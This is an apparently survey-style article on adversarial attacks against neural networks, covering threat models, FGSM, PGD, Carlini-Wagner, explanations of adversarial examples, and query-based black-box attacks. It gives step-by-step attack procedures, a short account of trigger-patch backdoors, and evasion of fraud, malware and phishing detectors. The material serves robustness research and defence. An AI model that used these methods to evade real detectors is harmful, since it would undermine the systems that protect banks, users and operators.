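# Adversarial attacks on neural networks, architecture by architecture

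## Neural networks, input gradients and threat models

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the data the network works on, meant to make it err in a way that suits the attacker. The change can be as slight as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which can confuse a car's road-sign recogniser, or some harmless words added to a spam email, which may get it past a filter. The study of such attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

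Networks vary widely in their inputs and outputs, and the attacks vary with them. In most attacks, though, the attacker calculates how a small change to the input would change the network's error, then moves the input in the direction that furthers the attack.

### From weighted sums to an input gradient

A neural network is a chain of simple steps. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, write the chain as

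z⁽⁰⁾ = x,  z⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾z⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here x is the input, W⁽ˡ⁾ and b⁽ˡ⁾ are the weights and biases of layer l, and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ, all the layers together would reduce to a single weighted sum. An older choice for σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number t to a value between 0 and 1. A common newer choice is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

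The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples by shifting each weight a little against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes.

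Backpropagation computes all these gradients in one backward sweep. The network first processes the input as usual, storing every layer's output. The algorithm then works backward from the loss, applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time. It multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output by the slope of σ and by the layer's weights to get the derivative with respect to the previous layer's output. The gradients of the weights follow from these derivatives and the stored outputs.

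Backpropagation can continue past the first layer's weights, and one more multiplication gives the derivative of the loss with respect to x, the input gradient. As Xu and colleagues point out, the algorithm that makes training practical therefore also gives attackers what they need. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the example, the reverse of training.

For a small network one can write the result out in full. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, did so for a network with a single hidden layer and sigmoid functions throughout. Let g be the output, aₖ the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ the weight from input feature i to that unit, and wₖ the weight from the unit to the output. Then

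∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) vₖᵢ

Each term of the sum corresponds to one path from feature i to the output, and is the product of the weight into the hidden unit, the weight out of it, and the slope of its sigmoid. The factor g(1 − g) in front equals 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999, so the gradient can almost vanish where the network is very confident. This happened when Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. On most files their search stalled after a few steps, which made neural networks look much more robust than support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The search worked once they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, so a tiny gradient is poor evidence that a network is safe.

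### Six families of network

The multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network, is the plain chain described above. It takes a fixed-length row of numbers, such as the columns of a loan application, and returns a score for each class or a single predicted quantity. An attacker changes the column values within each column's limits. For example, a count must remain a whole number.

A convolutional network takes a grid, usually the pixels of an image, and returns class scores for the image or boxes around the objects in it. It slides small filters across the grid to detect local patterns, so it is in effect a fully connected network with most of its weights set to zero. The attacker changes pixels, either by editing the image file or by placing something in front of the camera.

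Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of the earlier ones. They output either a label for the whole sequence or a second sequence, such as the transcript of a recording. The attacker swaps, inserts or misspells tokens (words or pieces of words) in text, and alters audio samples (the numbers that record the sound wave) in speech.

The input to a graph neural network is a set of nodes, each with a list of features, and the edges that join them, such as bank accounts and the payments between them. In the common convolutional form, each layer computes H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(ÂH⁽ˡ⁾W⁽ˡ⁾), where H holds the features of all nodes and Â is a matrix derived from the edges. Multiplying by Â mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. The output is typically a label for each node. An attacker can add or delete edges or edit node features, and the mixing lets them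 corrupt the prediction for one node by tampering with another.

In an autoencoder, the encoder compresses the input into a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code, so the output is a reconstruction rather than a class. The attacker changes the input to shift the code far enough that the decoder produces something else.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator produces synthetic samples, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, not to an outside attacker. Once trained, the generator turns a random latent code, or in some versions an input image, into a new image. The attacker can change that code or input image.

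Pixels and sound samples can change by small amounts, so an attacker can follow the input gradient almost directly. But an edge in a graph either exists or does not, and no word is one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Attacks on text and graphs therefore need an extra technique, such as a relaxation, which temporarily treats a yes-or-no choice as a number between 0 and 1 so that the attacker can use the gradient.

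### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. It is usually written x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the common formal definition, in which x′ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation allowed. The definition rests on the assumption that a change this small doesn't alter the true class. Many papers also require that the model classified the original x correctly.

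Most work uses an Lp norm for D. L0 counts the changed features, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. In a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels (784 in all) with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three measures. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the first of these changes and an L2 budget of 1.5 allows only the second, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is stated.

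The choice of norm depends on the data. Where features are either present or absent, L0 is more natural than L∞. Biggio and colleagues used the sum of the absolute changes (L1), which for their PDF files was the number of keywords the attacker had added. None of these measures matches human perception perfectly, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges, though it uses three of them. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms by arguing that a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although resistance to small Lp changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks. The norms also allow two laboratories to test the same claim.

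The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed this on handwritten digits, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

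*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls it a misconception that, where security is at stake, an adversarial example must be as close to the original as possible. The practice began with Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the closest one. An attacker who is allowed a larger perturbation would use the whole budget to make the model confidently wrong, since an input that barely crosses the decision boundary may stop working if the model changes slightly. The minimal perturbation is still a fair measure of how sensitive a model is.

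Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. If C(x) is the class the model assigns to x and y is the true class, an untargeted attack succeeds whenever C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes. Some of the security literature instead uses "targeted" for an attack on particular users or samples, and Biggio and Roli keep this older sense.

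### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

Everything so far concerns evasion, the main subject here, in which the attacker alters a trained model's inputs and leaves the model alone. Evasion also happens outside laboratories, though often in a cruder form than the research suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the study found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of gradient-based optimisation.

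In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, or the model during training, and the damage appears once the model is in use. For example, security companies collect malware from public repositories to train their detectors, and an attacker can submit files to those repositories. Some attackers want to make the model useless in general, while others want it to fail on a few chosen inputs.

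A backdoor is a poisoning attack that uses a trigger. In the first such attack on image classifiers, published by Gu and colleagues in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The network learns to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker therefore has to tamper with both the training data and the input to be misclassified.

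Privacy attacks are meant to obtain information and need not cause any error. An attacker may query a model to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training set (membership inference), recover parts of the training data, or copy the model (model extraction). Extraction also matters for evasion, because an attacker can compute gradients on a good copy.

### Threat models

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability (what they can change). Carlini and colleagues treat a threat model as a condition of doing science, since without one no experiment could contradict the claim. For example, if a defence is claimed to withstand perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack within that limit refutes the claim. A successful attack under an L∞ limit of 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but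 it does not refute the claim.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's answers to queries, which may be full probabilities or just the winning class. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attack is completely black-box, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels and roughly what pictures it was trained on.

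White-box access is the most common setting for evaluation, though it may seem unrealistic, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate picture of a defence, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The setting also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except a secret key.

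For an image classifier, *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) offers a typical threat model:

- Goal: make the classifier mislabel a given image. Any wrong label will do.
- Knowledge: complete. The attacker has the parameters and the training data, and knows the defence well enough to adapt to it.
- Capability: change the image imperceptibly, with the help of gradients. In an experiment a norm and a value of ε take the place of "imperceptibly".

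A credit card fraud detector needs a different threat model. The entries below follow *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which describes the attacker's position before proposing its own attack.

- Goal: have a fraudulent payment pass as genuine. The opposite error is of no use to the thief.
- Knowledge: partial. A skilled attacker might obtain any single fact, by deceiving an employee for example, but hardly on a scale that would threaten the system. The detector also uses aggregated features, which the details of a single payment do not reveal.
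- Capability: choose features of the payment, but not those fixed by the card.

*FRAUD-RLA* adds that imperceptibility should not be one of the fraudster's goals. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, however, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) considered it an advantage that their altered records were harder for people to notice. They adapted image attacks to fraud data at Sony and reported a success rate of 100%. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a human analyst reviews the payments. If one does, appearance matters, though what looks suspicious in a payment record has little to do with the Euclidean length of δ. Limiting the attacker's knowledge of the detector gives the bank little protection, since *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found fraud detectors vulnerable both to black-box attacks and to adversarial examples made on a different model.

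Success rates obtained under such different threat models cannot be ranked against each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about robots, where a backdoor that steers the robot to a chosen action poses a different risk from a printed patch that only degrades its performance.

### Spam filters, PDF files and an ostrich

Attacks on learned filters predate the rise of deep networks. Biggio and Roli, who took part in some of this work, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters, which add up one weight per word. They showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past these filters and leave the message readable. Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks. Early in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their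 most aggressive evasion strategy had worked for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against one such classifier, and they credited its nonlinearity. Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack was the wrong one, and later that year they used the gradient instead. They only added keywords to each PDF, since removing content can corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough against a linear support vector machine, and the attack worked nearly as well when they computed it on a surrogate, a stand-in model trained on just 100 files. The same method also defeated nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. In the same year Szegedy and colleagues did a similar calculation to understand what image networks had learned, not to study attackers. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. By Biggio and Roli's account, they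 expected to see the object or its background visibly transformed. Instead, the pictures looked untouched, but AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them as an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples", and found that many of them also fooled networks with different settings or different training data.

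## How a gradient is turned into a perturbation

The input gradient supplies a direction. An attacker still has to decide how far to move and what counts as success, and most white-box attacks do this by solving one of two problems. In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker chooses ε beforehand and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and y is the true class. In the smallest-change problem, the attacker chooses the wrong answer t beforehand and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

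minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t

An untargeted attack needs only C(x + δ) ≠ y. In both problems x + δ must remain a valid input, which for an image usually means pixel values between 0 and 1. The loss of a deep network has many peaks and valleys, so attackers settle for approximate solutions.

### A penalty in place of a constraint

The condition C(x + δ) = t gives a gradient method nothing to work with, because a class label jumps from one value to another and is flat everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised

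c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The loss is now computed for the target class, so it is low when the network assigns t a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily distortion counts against this loss. If c is large, the solution stays close to x and the network's classification doesn't change. If c is small, the network classifies the result as t, but the change is larger than necessary. For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues ran a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within bounds. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients. They then used a line search over c to look for the point where the attack just succeeds. They describe this as finding the smallest c that works, but with the formula as printed, the largest working c gives the smallest change.

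The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). It is only approximate for neural networks, but it produced an adversarial example for every image tested. The average distortion on AlexNet was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The method required a lot of computation because each example took a series of full optimisation runs.

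### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step. Write g for the input gradient at x. Close to x the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker can only influence the sum. Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives

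δ = ε · sign(g)

and raises the estimated loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. Features with a tiny gradient move as far as those with a large one, since leaving them alone would save nothing. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

An L2 budget limits the perturbation's overall length to ε, so a larger change to one feature leaves less for the others. The estimated change in loss, g · δ, equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The best perturbation therefore points along the gradient and uses the whole budget, which gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂ and an estimated gain of ε‖g‖₂. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

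A network with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its score be

s = ReLU(2a − b) − 0.5 · ReLU(a + b)

where ReLU is the rectifier, and let a positive score mean class A and a negative one class B. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 the two rectifiers receive 0.8 and 1.0, so s = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the answer is A. Both rectifiers are active, so the gradient is (2 − 0.5, −1 − 0.5) = (1.5, −1.5). To lower the score with ε = 0.15, the attacker reduces a and raises b by 0.15 each. At the new input (0.45, 0.55) the score is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and the answer has changed to B. The linear estimate, 0.3 − 0.15 × (1.5 + 1.5), is also −0.15. It is exact because both rectifiers stayed on.

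An L2 step of length 0.15 in the same direction reaches only about (0.494, 0.506), where the score is −0.018. This is close to the smallest change that works. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that on a single linear piece of a ReLU network, a step along the gradient just longer than |s|/‖g‖₂ flips the answer, provided that the piece extends that far and the true class does not change on the way. Here |s|/‖g‖₂ is 0.3/2.12, or about 0.14, and a step of exactly that length reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the score is zero. DeepFool, an attack on image networks, repeats this kind of step until the label changes.

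### Many small steps

A single long step goes wrong when the gradient changes along the way. With ε = 0.4, FGSM moves the two-input network straight to (0.2, 0.8). The first rectifier switches off before it gets there, and the score stops falling at −0.5, although the linear estimate was −0.9. Four steps of 0.1, with a fresh gradient each time, do better:

| Step | Input (a, b) | Score | Gradient at that point |
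|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.3 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.3 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.6 | undefined (rectifier exactly at zero) |

After step 3, the best move is to raise both inputs, which a single sign step from the start would not have shown. The final score of −0.6 is the lowest possible within the budget.

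Kurakin and colleagues introduced this repeated form of FGSM in 2016 as the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made a standard test a year later, adds random starting points. The procedure for both is:

1. Start at x′ = x for the basic iterative method, or at a random point within the budget for PGD.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at x′.
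3. Move x′ by a step of size α, using the sign of the gradient under L∞ or the gradient scaled to length 1 under L2.
4. Project x′ back into the allowed region. Under L∞, clip every feature to within ε of its original value. Under L2, shrink δ to length ε if it has grown longer. Then clip to the valid range of the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. For PGD, run the whole search again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

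If the step size α times the number of steps is less than ε, the search can never use its whole budget, and if α is too large, it jumps over the best point. In the example, a fifth step of 0.1 would lead to (0.5, 0.9) before projection, if the rectifier's slope at zero is taken as zero. Projection would return b to its limit of 0.8, and the score would rise back to −0.45. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) used 50 steps of ε/4 with five restarts, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) used 100 steps of ε/10. These settings give total path lengths of 12.5ε and 10ε, which allow the search to reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it.

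The random start protects against an unrepresentative gradient at x itself, where the loss may be almost flat because the network is very confident. It also gives the search several chances to find a higher peak in the loss. But a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out. The paper used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, to tighten that bound.

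### Carlini and Wagner's use of logits

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest-change problem in 2016 with a different penalty. For the L2 norm, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and κ ≥ 0 is a margin the attacker chooses. If the target's logit is 3 below the highest, f equals 3. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, after which the optimiser only has to shrink δ. With a larger κ, the optimiser continues until the target's logit is higher by κ, so the network misclassifies the example with more confidence. The usual loss keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so the optimiser keeps distorting the input more than the attack needs.

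Using logits also avoids the flat regions that softmax creates. If the correct class's logit in a two-class network is 20 higher than the other, softmax gives that class a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is proportional to the remaining 2 × 10⁻⁹, so rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can distort it or reduce it to zero. The difference between the logits still has a gradient of ordinary size.

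The constant c now multiplies the attack term instead of the distortion, so the smallest c that succeeds gives the smallest change. A binary search finds this c. To keep pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as (tanh w + 1)/2 and optimised w, which can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, conclude from this work that an attack's strength depends critically on its objective and constraints.

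### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Rectifiers and similar units are designed to behave almost linearly so that training goes smoothly, and they reasoned that small changes to many inputs of a linear function can add up to a large change in its output. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks creates adversarial examples, and that these sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered throughout the space of images.

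Suppose a linear score has 784 weights, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, each of size 0.05, and let ε = 0.1. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If every pixel moves by 0.1 with a random sign, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14. The two perturbations are equally large in both L∞ and L2. If the score is the logit of a two-class classifier that gave the right class a probability of 0.9, the aligned change cuts the probability to about 0.15, while a typical random change leaves it near 0.89. For n weights of average size m, the aligned shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n.

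In early tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, which has a single layer of weights, got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A perturbation this large is easy to see on a digit, but they argued that it was acceptable because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people could still read the images. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time. None of these networks had a defence, so the results matter today mainly as evidence that a single linear step could be enough to fool a network.

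Other results from the same work also support the linear account. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits followed nearly straight lines and the network misclassified the digit over long unbroken stretches, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Training on random noise hardly helped, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. A maxout network trained with random ±ε noise on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples.

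### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the growth of εmn proves little, since the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 size of the perturbation that fooled them on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but this is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no harder to see on the large images. This is evidence against the number of pixels being in itself a cause of adversarial examples. But the extra pixels were interpolated from the old ones and added hardly any information, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the number of independent directions matters.

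Their other counterexample uses two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images ignores the left half and weights all the pixels on the right equally. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which produces a genuine member of the other class, so the classifier has no adversarial examples even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

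Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values. A decision boundary can cross the sheet in the right place but tilt so far that it lies close to the data on both sides. For example, suppose two classes are centred at +1 and −1 on one feature, while a second feature stays within 0.001 of zero. The score x₁ + 100x₂ separates the classes well because the second term is at most 0.1 in size. But lowering x₂ by just over 0.01 changes the answer for a point at x₁ = 1. Nothing in the training data penalises the large weight.

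For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the averages of the two classes. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can bring this angle close to 90 degrees with almost no loss of accuracy. In one calculation, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across it, and a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

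Regularisation, which discourages large weights, should then reduce the problem. Szegedy and colleagues' results for three linear digit classifiers fit this prediction. As they raised the penalty on large weights from 10⁻⁴ to 1, the average distortion needed to defeat the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.14, though the test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%. The theory applies less clearly to deep networks, where Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and model averaging gave no significant protection.

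### Features that people do not use

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the data rather than the network. They call any function f of the input a feature. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average under attack, E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)], is also positive, where the attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each input. Many patterns in images are useful but not robust. A network trained only for accuracy will rely on them, and an attacker can reverse them with a change that people don't notice.

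Their main experiment strongly supports this view, and Crawford and colleagues got the same result when they repeated it. They used PGD to push each training image towards a wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. In one version the new class was always the next on the list, so to a person every label looked wrong in the same systematic way. A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in unaltered images, because a boundary tilted along an uninformative direction would not produce this result.

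The account is incomplete, though, because some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights instead of predictive features. Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs. To identify bugs, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and check whether the perturbation also shifts the copies' average prediction. Under weak attacks, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs, but past a certain attack strength, most used predictive features.

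Random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes confirmed the difference. Among ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% kept the attacker's label after these changes. Among the examples that Crawford and colleagues built specifically not to work on the copies, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% returned to the original image's label. Both groups had a perturbation budget of 16/255, so perturbation size does not explain the difference. Crawford and colleagues add that the two types probably form a continuum.

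Crawford and colleagues also doubt that anyone has removed non-robust features from a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues had built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that was meant to exclude them. Ordinary training on Crawford's rebuilt version gave a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at ε = 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. Their measure showed that the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

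*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding about non-robust features to medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. If that is right, these features can cause errors even without an attacker.

### Crowded representations and oversized classes

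*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) tried to unify the earlier explanations through learning theory. It proposed that as training data increases, the probability of an error can shrink faster than the largest error, which persists in small regions. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between different architectures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still found no widely accepted explanation, and proposed one based on what happens inside the network.

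Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target, just as small weights added up in the linear account.

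Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, and varied how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network.

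Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack on a small linear network from the geometry of its features. PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, so the last layer's geometry may explain little in a network without such a bottleneck. Strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 by making the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues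 therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may differ between networks.

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues revived the argument about dimension in a different form. They collected images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability and measured how many directions those images vary in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they vary in about 3,060 out of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If the region that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, but even in the most robust networks the classes had about 250 dimensions.

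The way the images were generated weakens the causal claim. Each one began as random noise, which gradient ascent altered until the network was confident. If a fragile network needs only a faint change before it calls noise a cat, its "cats" are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The high dimension then partly reflects the same fragility.

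## Attacks without access to gradients, and transfer between networks

The attacks described so far need the target's weights, which the operator of a commercial service keeps secret. An outsider can still send inputs and read the answers. A score-based attack uses the probabilities or logits the service returns, while a decision-based attack uses only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the adversarial example on a different network and then sends it to the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, single out transfer as a practical risk because the attacker can prepare the attack without contacting the target.

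### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the class probabilities can compute the loss, and can therefore measure its slope. For feature i, the attacker raises the feature by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This finite-difference estimate is accurate, but it takes two queries per feature. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries and a ten-step attack takes about three million. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists Amazon's price for image recognition as 1,300 US dollars per million queries. At that rate, one gradient costs about $390 and the ten-step attack about $3,900. So many near-identical queries may also alert the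 operator. The ZOO attack, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduced the number of queries by measuring only a few randomly chosen pixels at each step.

Natural evolution strategies, which Ilyas and colleagues applied to the problem in 2018, change all the features at once:

1. Draw n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, with each entry from a normal distribution.
2. Query the target at x′ + σuⱼ and x′ − σuⱼ for every direction, where σ is a small step.
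3. Estimate the gradient as (1/2σn) · Σⱼ [L(x′ + σuⱼ) − L(x′ − σuⱼ)] uⱼ, so that directions in which the loss rises get a positive weight and those in which it falls a negative one.
4. Take a PGD step with this estimate, project back into the budget, and start again.

With n = 50, each step takes 100 queries. The estimate is very rough: if the loss is nearly linear around x′, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)) for d features, or 0.018 for this image. The attack still works because the errors of successive estimates mostly cancel, while the small correct component adds up. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack on Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier.

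Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019), dispenses with gradients and searches at random. In its L∞ version:

1. Start with a perturbation of vertical stripes, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel.
2. Choose a square at a random position and reset the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each channel.
3. Query the target. Keep the change if it reduced the true class's lead over the other classes, and undo it otherwise.
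4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

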